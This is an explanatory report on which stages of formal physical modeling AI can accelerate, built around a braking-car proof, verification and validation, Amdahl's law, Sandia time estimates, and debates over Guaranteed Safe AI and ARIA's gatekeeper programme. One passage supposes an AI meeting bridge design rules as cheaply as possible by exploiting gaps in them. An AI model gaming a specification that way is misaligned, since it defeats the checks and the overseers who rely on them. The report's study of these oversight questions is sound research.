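# Which steps of formal physical modeling AI coding and math skill can accelerate

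## What a formal physical model is and how one gets made

A formal physical model describes a machine or a natural process in a language with exact meaning, so that a computer can simulate it or check proofs about it. A formal model of a car, for example, consists of equations for its motion, the rule by which its software applies the brakes, and the values each quantity may take. A drawing of the car with notes on its brakes is not a formal model, because two engineers may read it differently. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) lists proofs about cars, trains, aircraft and surgical robots that use formal models.

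Most such machines are hybrid systems, in which discrete decisions by software interact with continuous physical motion. A car's controller, for example, decides many times a second whether to brake, and between decisions the car moves according to Newton's laws. Ordinary programming languages have no construct for continuous motion. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) surveys differential dynamic logic, in which a model is a program that can contain differential equations alongside the usual assignments, choices and loops. The modeler can also leave unknowns unspecified, such as when the car in front will slow down. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks proofs in this logic, and researchers have used it on ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

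People want formal models because tests cover only the situations somebody tried, whereas a proof covers every situation the model allows. But the proof holds only relative to the model. No one can prove from a controller's code alone that a car will not hit a wall, because that also depends on the brakes, tires and road, which enter the proof only as the modeler described them. Interest in formal models has risen since AI systems became fast at writing code and finding proofs, which are two of the six kinds of work that go into a model people can rely on. The other four depend on physical measurement or human judgement.

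### A proof about a braking car

Take a vehicle that travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) toward an obstacle 80 m ahead. The model of its braking consists of two equations:

x' = v,  v' = −b

Here x is the distance covered since braking began, v is the speed, b is the deceleration that the brakes supply, and the prime marks a rate of change. Quesel and colleagues derive the stopping distance for such a model step by step. If v is the speed at the moment the brakes engage, then after t seconds the speed has dropped to v − bt, which reaches zero at t = v/b. Adding up the distance covered until then gives v²/2b. The vehicle therefore stops in time for an obstacle at distance d if

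v² ≤ 2bd

With b = 6 m/s² the left side is 900 and the right side 960. The vehicle stops in 75 m and has 5 m to spare. Differential dynamic logic puts the whole claim into one line:

v² ≤ 2bd ∧ x = 0 ∧ b > 0 → [x' = v, v' = −b & v ≥ 0] x ≤ d

The assumptions are to the left of the arrow. The square brackets contain the motion, with v ≥ 0 added because braking does not drive a car backward. The last part, x ≤ d, is the specification, an exact statement of the property the system must have. The whole formula means that the vehicle never passes the obstacle from any start that meets the assumptions.

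The proof uses the quantity v² + 2bx, which stays constant while the vehicle brakes because its rate of change is 2v·(−b) + 2b·v = 0. It equals 900 at the start. Since v² cannot be negative, 2bx never exceeds 900, so with b = 6, x is at most 75 m. Such a quantity serves as a certificate, a mathematical object that may be hard to find but is easy to check. This makes the work suitable for AI, because users need to trust only the checker, not whoever or whatever found the certificate. The part of KeYmaera X on which the soundness of its proofs depends has fewer than 2,000 lines of code.

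Now suppose that it rains, and the wet road allows a deceleration of only 4.5 m/s². The vehicle now needs 100 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s, or 48 km/h. Every step of the proof is still correct, but the proof applies only to a vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s².

### Verification and validation

Engineers call the check that succeeded here verification and the check that nobody made validation. Verification means checking that a model or a piece of code does what its specification says. Validation means checking that the model matches the real system well enough for its purpose, by comparing it with measurements. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) distinguishes the two in much the same way, and NAFEMS, an association of simulation engineers, assigns verification to mathematics and validation to physics. The proof about the braking car is verification, and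 so is a test that a simulation solves the two equations accurately. Validation would have required braking a real vehicle on a wet road.

Platzer illustrates the gap with a verified model of a bouncing ball. Renaming the file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" and proving the model again makes no car safer. The model also fails for real balls, because the proof assumes that a ball loses no speed when it hits the ground. Real balls do stay below their starting height, but this proof gives no reason to believe that.

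Validation is defined relative to a model's purpose, so we can't say whether a model is valid until we know what it will be used for. A deceleration of 6 m/s² may be a good assumption for a vehicle that never leaves a dry test track. NASA uses the term "domain of validation" for the range of inputs over which a model's results agree with whatever engineers compare them with. If every test drive took place on dry asphalt, wet roads lie outside that domain.

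The verified controller may also differ from the one that drives the car. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of a safety model for self-driving cars, notes that the proof leaves open whether the model represents real driving and whether the software is faithful to the model. In practice the software may be a neural network, as in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025). Both studies turn to ModelPlex, a method that derives a runtime monitor from the verified model. This program checks during operation whether the real system still behaves as the model assumes. On the wet road, a monitor that tracked speed would soon detect that the car was losing only 4.5 m/s each second where the model requires 6, but the car would already be braking as hard as it could. Monitoring protects people only if a safe action is still available when the monitor detects a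 problem.

### World model, safety specification and verifier

Much of the present interest in formal physical models comes from a proposal for AI safety, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In it, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, and that every such system should come with a quantitative guarantee. Their scheme has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm. For the braking car, the two equations are the world model, x ≤ d is the safety specification and KeYmaera X is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues answer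 the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough by arguing that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They also show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that lower bound is about 37%, so a proof over a long period gives little assurance unless the model is very accurate at every step.

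The British research agency ARIA funds a programme that grew out of these ideas. In May 2026 its director, Ammann, reported in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had progressed faster than the programme had expected in early 2024. The programme therefore moved £18 million set aside for fine-tuning AI models into tools for modeling and proof. Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. In the braking example, they would have to audit the value b = 6, which no prover can check.

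### The six stages

Published accounts divide the work of modeling in different ways. NASA's list runs from design through verification and validation to release, then starts again for each use of the model. *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* (Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David, 2026), an overview of AI's role in simulation studies, covers the work from specifying a model to analyzing its output. This report sorts the work into six stages by the kind of labor involved, to help show what AI can accelerate.

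| Stage | Input | Output | What shows that it is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the model code | A description of the system, its equations and the intended use | Code that a computer can simulate or a prover can read | The code runs and reproduces cases with known answers |
| Proving properties | The model code and a specification | A proof or certificate | A trusted checker accepts it |
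| Choosing assumptions | Knowledge of the system and of the intended use | A list of simplifications and parameter ranges, with reasons | People who know the system find no omission that would matter for the use |
| Collecting data | The parameters that need values | Measurements with a record of their origin and uncertainty | Every parameter that affects the answer has a traceable value and an error range |
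| Running experiments | Predictions from the model and a test plan | Comparisons of predicted and measured behavior | Agreement within a tolerance set beforehand, across the conditions of intended use |
| Obtaining expert sign-off | The evidence from all the other work, and a proposed use | A decision to accept, restrict or reject the model | An accountable person or body has approved the model for a stated use |

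For the braking car, the code takes only a few lines, and a simulated stop at 75 m is good evidence that they match the equations. Mistakes are harder to spot in larger models. Quesel and colleagues describe a cruise control that should keep a car at or below a set speed. If the modeler writes equations of motion that apply only while the speed is within the limit, the proof succeeds, even for a controller that only accelerates, because the model contains no motion above the limit. This is a silent error, a fault in a model that runs and gives plausible but wrong answers. A successful proof therefore doesn't show that the model is sound.

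Besides the value of b, the braking example assumes that the brakes act at once and with constant force, and that the reported 80 m is correct. An error in any of these assumptions could make the result wrong. At 30 m/s, a delay of one sixth of a second uses up the 5 m margin. Quesel and colleagues deal with delay by making the controller leave room for the distance the car may cover before the next decision. They also show why modelers leave out some details. A more realistic braking equation, with terms for brake torque, mass, friction and air drag, adds five variables, and the procedure that settles the final algebra of a proof can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. So they let the deceleration vary between a guaranteed minimum and a maximum, which adds one variable but still requires someone to judge what minimum the brakes can guarantee.

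Modelers take measurements both to build a model and to test it. Data collection supplies the numbers that go into the model, such as the deceleration of this vehicle with these tires on dry asphalt, wet asphalt and gravel. NASA asks for a "data pedigree", a record that traces each number from its source through every step of processing. Modelers may then adjust parameters until the results agree with the measurements, which is called calibration. Experiments test the calibrated model on cases not used in the adjustment. A model tuned to stops on dry roads will reproduce those stops, but this is weak evidence that it will be accurate in other conditions. *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025), a training module from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), bases a model's predictive capability on, among other things, a sufficient number of comparisons, the error in both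 model and measurements, and where the intended uses fall relative to the conditions tested. Modelers have to judge how many comparisons are sufficient, so this stage has no natural end.

Sign-off is the decision, based on the evidence, to allow a model to be used. ASME treats whether a model predicts well enough for its intended use as a separate question, and the answer also depends on practical matters such as cost and maintenance. A companion module, ASME's *VVUQ Intro Module Part 1 Credibility* (2025), has reviewers ask how closely the validation conditions resemble the real ones and what would happen if the result were wrong. A reviewer who asked these questions about the braking model would learn that nobody had tested it in rain, and might approve it only for dry roads. Such rules often follow an accident. NASA (2026), in the handbook that accompanies its standard, traces its rules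 to the investigation of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, which led to a call for better development, documentation and operation of models across the agency.

### Why the stages loop

No real project follows the table's stages in order from top to bottom. Modelers choose their main assumptions before they write any code, and they revise them for as long as the model is in use. Feldkamp and colleagues note that modelers return to earlier stages when they find problems in verification and validation. They also cite the simulation researcher Osman Balci, who regards verification and validation as activities that run through the whole study, since people can check even a written description of a system before programming it.

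A failed proof alone can start a loop, and such a loop takes place entirely inside the computer. When Quesel and colleagues tried to prove that a stop-sign controller with no rule about when to brake was safe, KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, produced a counterexample in which the car ran past the sign within a tenth of a time unit. The unfinished proof also contained the missing condition, a minimum braking force that depends on speed and distance, which the modeler could add to the design.

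The loop that starts on the wet road is longer. A test measures 4.5 m/s², and the modeler lowers the guaranteed minimum accordingly. Quesel and colleagues also offer a disturbance factor that scales the braking force, and a factor of 0.75 turns 6 into 4.5. The old proof no longer covers the case, because 900 exceeds 2 × 4.5 × 80 = 720. Either the vehicle must detect obstacles from 100 m away or its controller must hold the speed below about 26.8 m/s. Both remedies change the code and require a new proof, which may take minutes. They also change the vehicle's behavior, so engineers must return to the track and reviewers must re-examine a model they had already approved.

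### Amdahl's law

How much a project gains when some of its stages become faster follows from a rule of parallel computing, Amdahl's law:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

S is the speedup of the whole project (the old total time divided by the new one), p is the share of the original time spent on the accelerated part, and s is the factor by which that part became faster. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before.

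Suppose a model takes 100 working days, of which 40 go into code and proofs, so p = 0.4. (The 40 is made up for illustration; the real share has to be measured.) If AI makes the code and proofs ten times faster, they take 4 days, the project takes 64, and the speedup is S = 1/(0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 1.56. Even if they took no time, the project would still need 60 days, so the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p), which is about 1.67 here.

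*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the law to work that people share with AI agents. It treats the fraction of decisions that need human judgement as the part that is hard to speed up, and adds a separate limit from laboratory experiments, clinical trials and regulatory approval. The paper also raises a counterargument, Gustafson's law, under which people use a faster tool to do more work in the same time. For example, a modeling team might use the 36 days it saved to write the code and proofs for nine more versions of the model, at 4 days each.

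The formula assumes that the stages follow one another and that the remaining 60 days stay at 60, and modeling projects may not meet these conditions. If a test crew prepares the track while programmers write the code, faster programming may not bring the end date forward. Silent errors in AI-written code could lengthen the 60 days, since someone has to find them on the track or in review. The 60 days could also shrink if better models let engineers run fewer tests.

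## Three views of what limits modeling once AI writes code and proofs

People who write about AI and formal modeling disagree about what will happen to those remaining 60 days. Some expect physical tests and measurements to be the limit, since reasoning can't replace a measurement that nobody has made. Others hold that formalization, which means putting a system and its requirements into exact language and proving things about them, took the most effort. If AI makes that easy, they argue, engineers could assure systems that they can now only test. Still others expect work to be delayed by the need for people to decide whether the assumptions and specifications are right. Some writers hold more than one of these views. Ammann, for example, argues both that AI will make formalization easier and that human judgement will matter more.

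### Physical evidence becomes the limit

In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, asks what would hold science back if AI did nearly all of its computer work better, faster and more cheaply than people. He leaves open whether and when this will happen. He argues that it would cause a "scarcity inversion", in which hypotheses, software, simulations and analyses become abundant and four other things become scarce by comparison.

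One limit is selection, or deciding which questions and candidates deserve more effort. Another is physical access to instruments, specimens and facility time. A third is validation, which in DeBardeleben's sense includes both comparing a model with measurements and working out which claims the evidence supports and how confidently. The fourth is institutional choice, or deciding whether those claims justify an action or a risk and who is responsible for it.

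He illustrates this with a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions, and simulations cut the list to forty. The program picks six to synthesize, but the instrument schedule has room for only two. Someone must then link the measurements to calibration records, processing history and model assumptions before anyone can declare a composition successful. If the agents proposed a hundred thousand compositions instead, the laboratory would still measure two.

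Some fields avoid this problem because a computer can both generate candidates and check them. DeBardeleben's example is a 126-entry table of the largest known networks for given limits on the number of links per node and the number of steps between any two nodes. Between January and early October 2026, people submitted 192 new records, which changed 80 of the entries. He cautions that older records are incomplete and that the count does not prove AI was the cause. Still, the work was not slowed by physical testing. A formal physical model has this advantage only for its code and proofs. A computer cannot check the assumption that a wet road allows a deceleration of 6 m/s² unless somebody has measured it.

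DeBardeleben acknowledges that selecting and validating are also forms of reasoning, so they should take less effort with capable agents too. But he argues that a limit remains wherever a task depends on something inference cannot supply, such as a measurement nobody took or authority that has to come from an institution. This argument is convincing for physical access and institutional choice. It is weaker for selection and validation, where he accepts that agents can do much of the analysis.

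DeBardeleben argues that abundant AI reasoning might not fix project selection, because every project in a portfolio can look plausible while all of them rest on the same mistake. Agreement among several AI models is weak evidence if they learned from the same data. Similarly, if a thousand controllers were all designed for b = 6 m/s², checking them against one another would not reveal an error in that value. He therefore wants facilities to reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of the program.

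He also does not treat the supply of experiments as fixed. A validated simulation can rule out many candidates before they reach a laboratory, and automated laboratories can propose, run and analyze experiments in a loop. These laboratories work best with standard specimens and protocols, and help less in fields that depend on unique observations or large facilities. The simulations still depend on parameters and validation data from the real world.

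Dickson (2024) makes a more radical argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* than DeBardeleben, who worries that evidence arrives slowly. Dickson doubts that a strong proof about the physical world is possible at all in the near term, because proofs work on systems of symbols with fully specified rules, and physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of such rules. Engineers do predict how likely a bridge is to fail, but Dickson points out that they call the result an estimate and usually base it more on past failures than on a model.

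Even if the rules were complete, a prover would still need a model it could compute with and data to start it from. Dickson argues that predicting how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating the virus and the body together over years. In 2022 a leading group simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity, with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data are just as far from being available. A team at Google spent years mapping one millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain at the same resolution would fill more than a million petabytes.

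Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would probably get good at proving theorems. His doubts are about the earlier steps, modeling and specification. Experts have already spent millions of hours on these, and adding many more expert-level workers, human or AI, may not change much. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but the proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes some 20% of the failure risk to software. Amdahl's law applies here too, to risk instead of time, so on those figures perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

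Dickson also asks how, even with a flawless proof, a buyer would know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with the same circuits, no manufacturing defects and no hidden back door. Someone would have to inspect it, perhaps down to its smallest parts, and keep inspecting it.

Dickson's case is strongest for living things and for people. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds likewise says that proving DNA sequences harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, though he broadly favors using AI to write verified software. The case is weaker for machines, because a proof can use a sound overapproximation, a model that allows at least everything the real system can do, instead of a complete simulation. The range of decelerations in the braking model is an example. If someone can guarantee the minimum deceleration, we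 can prove that a car stops without understanding rubber at the level of molecules. But such a guarantee comes from measurement, and for some systems nobody knows how to give one. A commenter on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked for a sketch of a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

### Formalization was the limit

The opposing case begins with *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), which describes proving as a search problem. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length, but a short program can check any one of them quickly. The checker for one well-known proof language has 300 lines of code. Splitting a proof into parts makes the search far easier. If each symbol can take two values, a proof of 40 symbols has about 1.1 trillion candidates, while two separate halves of 20 symbols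 have about 2.1 million in total. AI had already mastered this kind of search in chess and Go, and Tegmark and Omohundro expected theorem proving to follow.

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the making of verified software into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023 they wrote that the last two were the hard ones. People had built an entire verified operating system kernel, seL4, but only with enormous effort. In their view, humans should stay in charge of the specification, with AI helping to check that nothing important is missing. If they are right about where the effort lies, AI removes the main obstacle to assurance, and projects that used to take too much effort become routine.

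Tegmark and Omohundro extend their claim to hardware. They hold that people can precisely model the behavior of physical, digital and even social systems, and they propose devices that check a formal rule before every action. For example, a drone would not fly without a valid proof that the flight complies with its rules. They support the need for proofs with Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful adversary may find it.

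For software this is a serious argument, since the axioms can describe the program exactly. Applied to a car, the theorem shows only that if no proof exists, the car crashes in some situation that the assumptions allow. It cannot establish whether the assumptions account for rain. Tegmark and Omohundro come close to conceding this in their list of open problems, where they note that a computation can only approximate a physical system. They call it a key challenge to bound the errors of that approximation and turn those bounds into bounds on behavior.

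Omohundro answered Dickson's point about the missing rules by saying that the fundamental laws are known. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity account for everything in ordinary experience, which excludes places such as the neighborhood of black holes. Engineers have built layers of models above those laws for things such as fluids, elastic materials and circuits, each with a known range of validity. Researchers have begun to write these models in proof assistants such as Lean, which are programs for writing and checking proofs.

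The two men are talking about different things. Physical laws can be complete without providing a rule that a prover could use, and nobody can calculate the grip of a tire from particle physics. To get from the laws to the tire, physicists use approximations that they trust for good reasons but have mostly not proved. Douglas (2026), in *Axioms for physical reasoning*, observes that most results in theoretical physics are not theorems and rest on arguments the community trusts. The paper codifies one such result, the Seiberg–Witten solution, in Lean. If a physicist enters a trusted argument as an axiom, Lean can check what follows from it but not the axiom itself.

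AI progress since 2023 has borne out the forecast about proofs but has not settled this dispute. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD within about two years. DeBardeleben cites OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a proof, produced with as many as 10,000 agents, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard model of fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. No real fluid reaches infinite speed, so such a theorem is valuable for what it shows about the model, namely where the equations must stop describing water.

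Omohundro's better reply is that engineers should design physical systems so that their correctness is easy to prove. Programmers can do this with a particular program, even though no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will ever halt. For the DNA synthesizer, which Dickson uses as an example of a hopeless proof, the manufacturer could build a machine that refuses any sequence without a digital signature from an approving organization, and prove only that the refusal cannot be bypassed. Nobody would have to predict what an arbitrary sequence would do to a human body. A comment beneath Dickson's post similarly complains that he attacks a far more ambitious proposal than the one its supporters made.

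This shrinks the physical model to one engineers can hope to handle, mainly of how well the lock and its sensors resist tampering. But someone on the approving body must now answer the hard question of which sequences are safe to sign.

Supporters often compare their aim to bridge building. In *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann said about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas engineers can now state a tiny probability of collapse for a given load. She doubts testing alone could achieve this for AI, partly because a powerful system may change the world so much that it no longer resembles the test cases. Omohundro adds that an engineer's design rules can be written as statements in Lean, so anyone can check that a new bridge follows them without trusting the designer.

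The comparison supports both sides. Omohundro himself says that engineers got their models and tables of material properties from both physics and experiment, and that the better they understand the physics, the fewer experiments they need. That last claim matters most for the 60 days, because if it holds for machines in general, better models will shorten the physical stages as well as the formal ones. However, the forces a bridge faces, such as gravity and weather, are not adversarial. An AI asked to satisfy the design rules as cheaply as possible might exploit gaps in them, and a proof that its design follows the rules would then be worth less than the same proof for a well-meaning engineer's design.

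More recently, Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, promotes what he calls vericoding, in which a person writes the formal specification and AI produces code with a proof that it complies. He reported success on 27% to 82% of tasks, depending on the language, and his team is applying the method to the messaging app Signal. The best case for low-effort formalization still comes from software, where the specification can refer to things inside the computer.

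### ARIA's change of course

ARIA has had to decide how to spend public money in light of these arguments. It launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. More broadly, it hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. Part of the programme was to develop specialized AI for modeling and proof.

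The agency dropped that part in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. He thought it more likely than not that no applicant for the AI work would be worth choosing, because commercial models would soon have many of the needed abilities. The programme stopped the selection before choosing a team, and the £18 million went to tools that general-purpose AI could use.

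ARIA had aimed the tools at control of physical machinery, but now also wanted them to serve software and hardware verification. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He favored such uses partly because AI was changing society sooner than expected, so the programme had to have an effect sooner, and information technology offers much faster feedback. He also argued that as AI systems take on longer and more complex research by themselves, people need tools to oversee that work well.

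Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026 adds a political reason. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient. The technical argument is close to Tegmark and Omohundro's. AI agents write in an hour what used to take a team months, verification has not kept up, and the effort of proof has historically grown too fast as systems get larger. A project by DARPA, the American defense research agency, had already shown that verified components such as seL4 could withstand sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a piloted helicopter. AI might reduce the effort needed to do this at scale.

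The plan for physical systems is to build a common language in which modelers can combine differential equations, random events, discrete control and neural networks. Ammann compares this ambition to the relational model of 1970, on which the database language SQL was later built. Where nobody can write a proof that, for example, a neural network keeps a power grid stable, AI could train a second network to serve as the certificate, and a small trusted program would check it. The programme would start with cybersecurity and move on to embedded devices, energy and transport as the tools mature.

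Verifying scientific models of climate, epidemics or economies is further off, and Ammann suggests that it may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. A modeler could then show that the parts of an epidemic model agree with one another, which is useful when many teams contribute to it, but not that the model's forecast is right.

ARIA's decision is only limited evidence. Commercial AI overtook the programme's plan, which supports the view that formal work is coming to require little effort. The programme then chose cybersecurity for its first uses, partly because feedback is faster there. This fits DeBardeleben's argument that work should speed up first where no physical experiment interrupts it. But the programme also chose cybersecurity because of the growing danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks, which would have been a reason to do so even if physical tests were quick.

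### Human judgement becomes the limit

Ammann expects trust to come to depend on specifications and assumptions. If checkers verify everything else, people can stop reading proofs, but they must review the remaining statements very carefully, and AI produces these faster than any team has had to review them before. The programme therefore funds tools that point reviewers to hidden assumptions, edge cases and counterexamples. Ammann defines success as a small human team being able to steer and audit the work of a much larger fleet of agents.

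Much of what the reviewers need to know is not written down. While building its models of the medicine supply, one team in Ammann's programme interviewed more than 80 people who work in that business. Other questions have no factual answer, such as how large a risk of a blackout is acceptable and who should decide. Ammann wants the people affected to have a say in such specifications, which requires deliberating and bargaining over the numbers later given to a prover as assumptions.

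*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) makes the case most sharply, though for ordinary software. Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, starts from a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could keep one copy of the 2 and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop the 2 altogether and return 1, 3, 4. An AI will pick one reading and write clean code for it. Lahiri calls the difference between what the user means and what the program does the intent gap. A formal specification can close the gap, but only if the specification is right, and only the user can judge that. He calls checking specifications the central bottleneck.

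Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts correct behavior and complete if it rejects incorrect behavior. A tester can estimate both before any code exists by confirming that the specification accepts examples of correct inputs and outputs, then altering the outputs and counting how many of the wrong ones it rejects. In one case, an AI wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and none to occur twice. Expert reviewers rated this specification as strong, yet a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

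The braking car has the same weakness. A car that never moves satisfies x ≤ d, so a customer would also want to require that the car moves. No proof of x ≤ d would reveal that this second requirement was missing.

Speed makes careful reading harder. DeBardeleben, who mainly expects physical limits, cites Mitchell and colleagues on how a dense stream of agent actions can overload overseers and turn review into routine approval. He also thinks that some decisions need a person or institution to answer for them. For example, after analysts calculate a risk, someone with authority must still accept it. An agent may control an experiment, but its future does not depend on how it behaves the way a responsible official's does.

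How far Lahiri's argument applies to physical models depends on the statement under review. Only people can decide whether a car should stop one meter or five meters before an obstacle, because the answer depends on what they want. But whether the brakes supply 6 m/s² of deceleration on a wet road is a question of fact. An experienced engineer may notice that the number looks too high for rain, which is very useful, but will then ask for a test. Checking a physical model therefore takes testing as well as human judgement, and a count of review hours alone would miss the testing.

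The supply of human judgement may also be less fixed than the argument assumes. The automated check that caught the empty list did part of the reviewers' job. Another system described by Lahiri looks for inputs on which several candidate programs disagree and asks the user only about those. In a study with 15 professional developers, it roughly doubled how often they correctly judged AI-written code. If similar tools worked for physical assumptions, one engineer could audit much more than today.

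Trust between organizations is harder to establish. Ammann writes that a proof is only as valuable as the set of parties willing to act on it, and a regulator who did not produce the proof needs a reason to believe that it describes the system actually in use. Dickson's example of the machine on the bench raises the same problem. He concludes that proofs about physical systems will always need heavy inspection, while Ammann considers the problem an open research question to which cryptography and supply-chain security may contribute.

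### Six points of dispute

The table lists the answers that must be true for each view to be right. People who hold the view state some of these answers, and the others follow from their arguments.

| Disputed point | Physical evidence is the limit | Formalization was the limit | Human judgement is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work in each stage | Data and experiments take most of the time | Code and proofs take much of it, or cost so much that projects never start | Choosing assumptions and reviewing take most of it |
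| Reliability of fast code and proofs | The worst errors appear only in physical tests | Automatic checkers catch most errors | Code can pass every check and answer the wrong question |
| Who finds wrong assumptions | Experimenters, by measuring | AI, by searching for counterexamples and comparing models | People who know the system and its use |
| Whether experiments speed up | Only where specimens and procedures are standard | Less important, because engineers need fewer of them | Perhaps, but people must still interpret the results |
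| Whether proofs reduce testing | Mostly for software faults | Substantially, for systems designed to be provable | As far as reviewers accept a proof in place of a test |
| What approval requires | Measurements under the conditions of use | A proof that anyone can check, about a machine that matches it | An accountable person who understands the evidence |

Time sheets could show how much of a project's work goes to each step, but they would be biased because they cover only projects that somebody decided to fund. If formal proof used to be too expensive to attempt, they would record few hours spent on it. Supporters of cheap formalization could therefore accept that experiments take up most of the hours in existing projects and still be right about the models that nobody built.

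A trusted checker rejects bad proofs, but simulation code has no equivalent check, so its errors can go unnoticed. Tegmark and Omohundro's arguments about easy checking therefore apply fully to proofs but only partly to simulations.

The dispute over who finds wrong assumptions depends on what kind of mistake is most common. A failed proof exposed the missing braking rule in the stop-sign controller, but a prover will not detect a false value for the brakes. An AI trained on the engineering literature might well point out that the value is typical of dry asphalt. If AI can do this reliably, reviewers will have less to check and less track time will be wasted on badly chosen tests, though AI still cannot supply the correct value for a particular car on a particular road.

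Automation could shorten the physical stages by making each test faster, and proofs could shorten them by making some tests unnecessary. How many tests a proof could replace depends on what they are for. A crew that drives a thousand laps to catch software faults might stop once the software has been proved correct. It would still need to measure grip on wet asphalt, because the proof relies on those measurements as assumptions.

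The need for approval can override all of this. Even if a proof made half the track tests redundant, the manufacturer would save nothing as long as the rules for braking systems still required them. The rules would stay the same until someone with the authority to change them was willing to take responsibility for doing so.

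## How modeling time divides between stages, and what speedup that permits

Few organizations keep time sheets detailed enough to show how modeling time divides between stages. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, didn't either, so for *DART System Analysis* (2005), Hardwick, Clay and colleagues asked its analysts to estimate how they spent their time. These estimates are more than twenty years old and serve here as a baseline for modeling without AI.

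Sandia's analysts mostly use finite element simulation, in which software divides an object's shape into a mesh of small blocks and solves the equations for forces or heat on them. Hardwick and colleagues split this work into ten steps. They first handed out a paper form, which failed because analysts couldn't see what their answers implied. A web tool worked better. For each step, analysts entered the time a first pass takes, the fraction of that work they repeat on a later visit, and the chance of moving from that step to each of the others. The tool calculated the total hours and the number of visits to each step, and analysts adjusted their entries until the results matched their experience.

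In December 2004, 23 analysts supplied 34 data sets this way. Hardwick and colleagues weighted the data sets by the workload that managers reported for nearly 70 full-time staff. The average analysis took about 1,800 hours, or 45 weeks of one person's work.

| Step | Share of engineering time | Average number of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Creating or editing the design model | 4% | 7.4 |
| Preparing the geometry for analysis | 21% | 11.8 |
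| Decomposing the geometry into simpler shapes | 32% | 12.5 |
| Meshing | 14% | 12.2 |
| Repairing and adjusting the mesh | 6% | 8.0 |
| Assigning parameters | 6% | 6.1 |
| Assembling the simulation model | 8% | 6.9 |
| Running the simulation | 4% | 6.5 |
| Processing the results | 5% | 5.9 |
| Archiving | 1% | 2.4 |

Geometry preparation, decomposition, meshing and mesh repair together took 73% of the time. Structural analysts usually wanted meshes of brick-shaped blocks, which software could not fit into complicated shapes automatically, so they had to cut each shape into simpler pieces. Heat-transfer analysts could use tetrahedra, which software places far more easily, and they spent 28% of their time on the same four steps.

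The figures stop at the first simulation and leave out the designer's own drawing time, later runs with other parameters, and all validation experiments. Hardwick and colleagues did no formal uncertainty analysis, and the analysts' estimates varied widely. Even among problems of the same type and difficulty, the standard deviation was usually more than half the average and often exceeded the average. Of the six stages of modeling, the study covers writing the model code and a small part of choosing parameter values, so it can't be used to estimate how long experiments or sign-off take.

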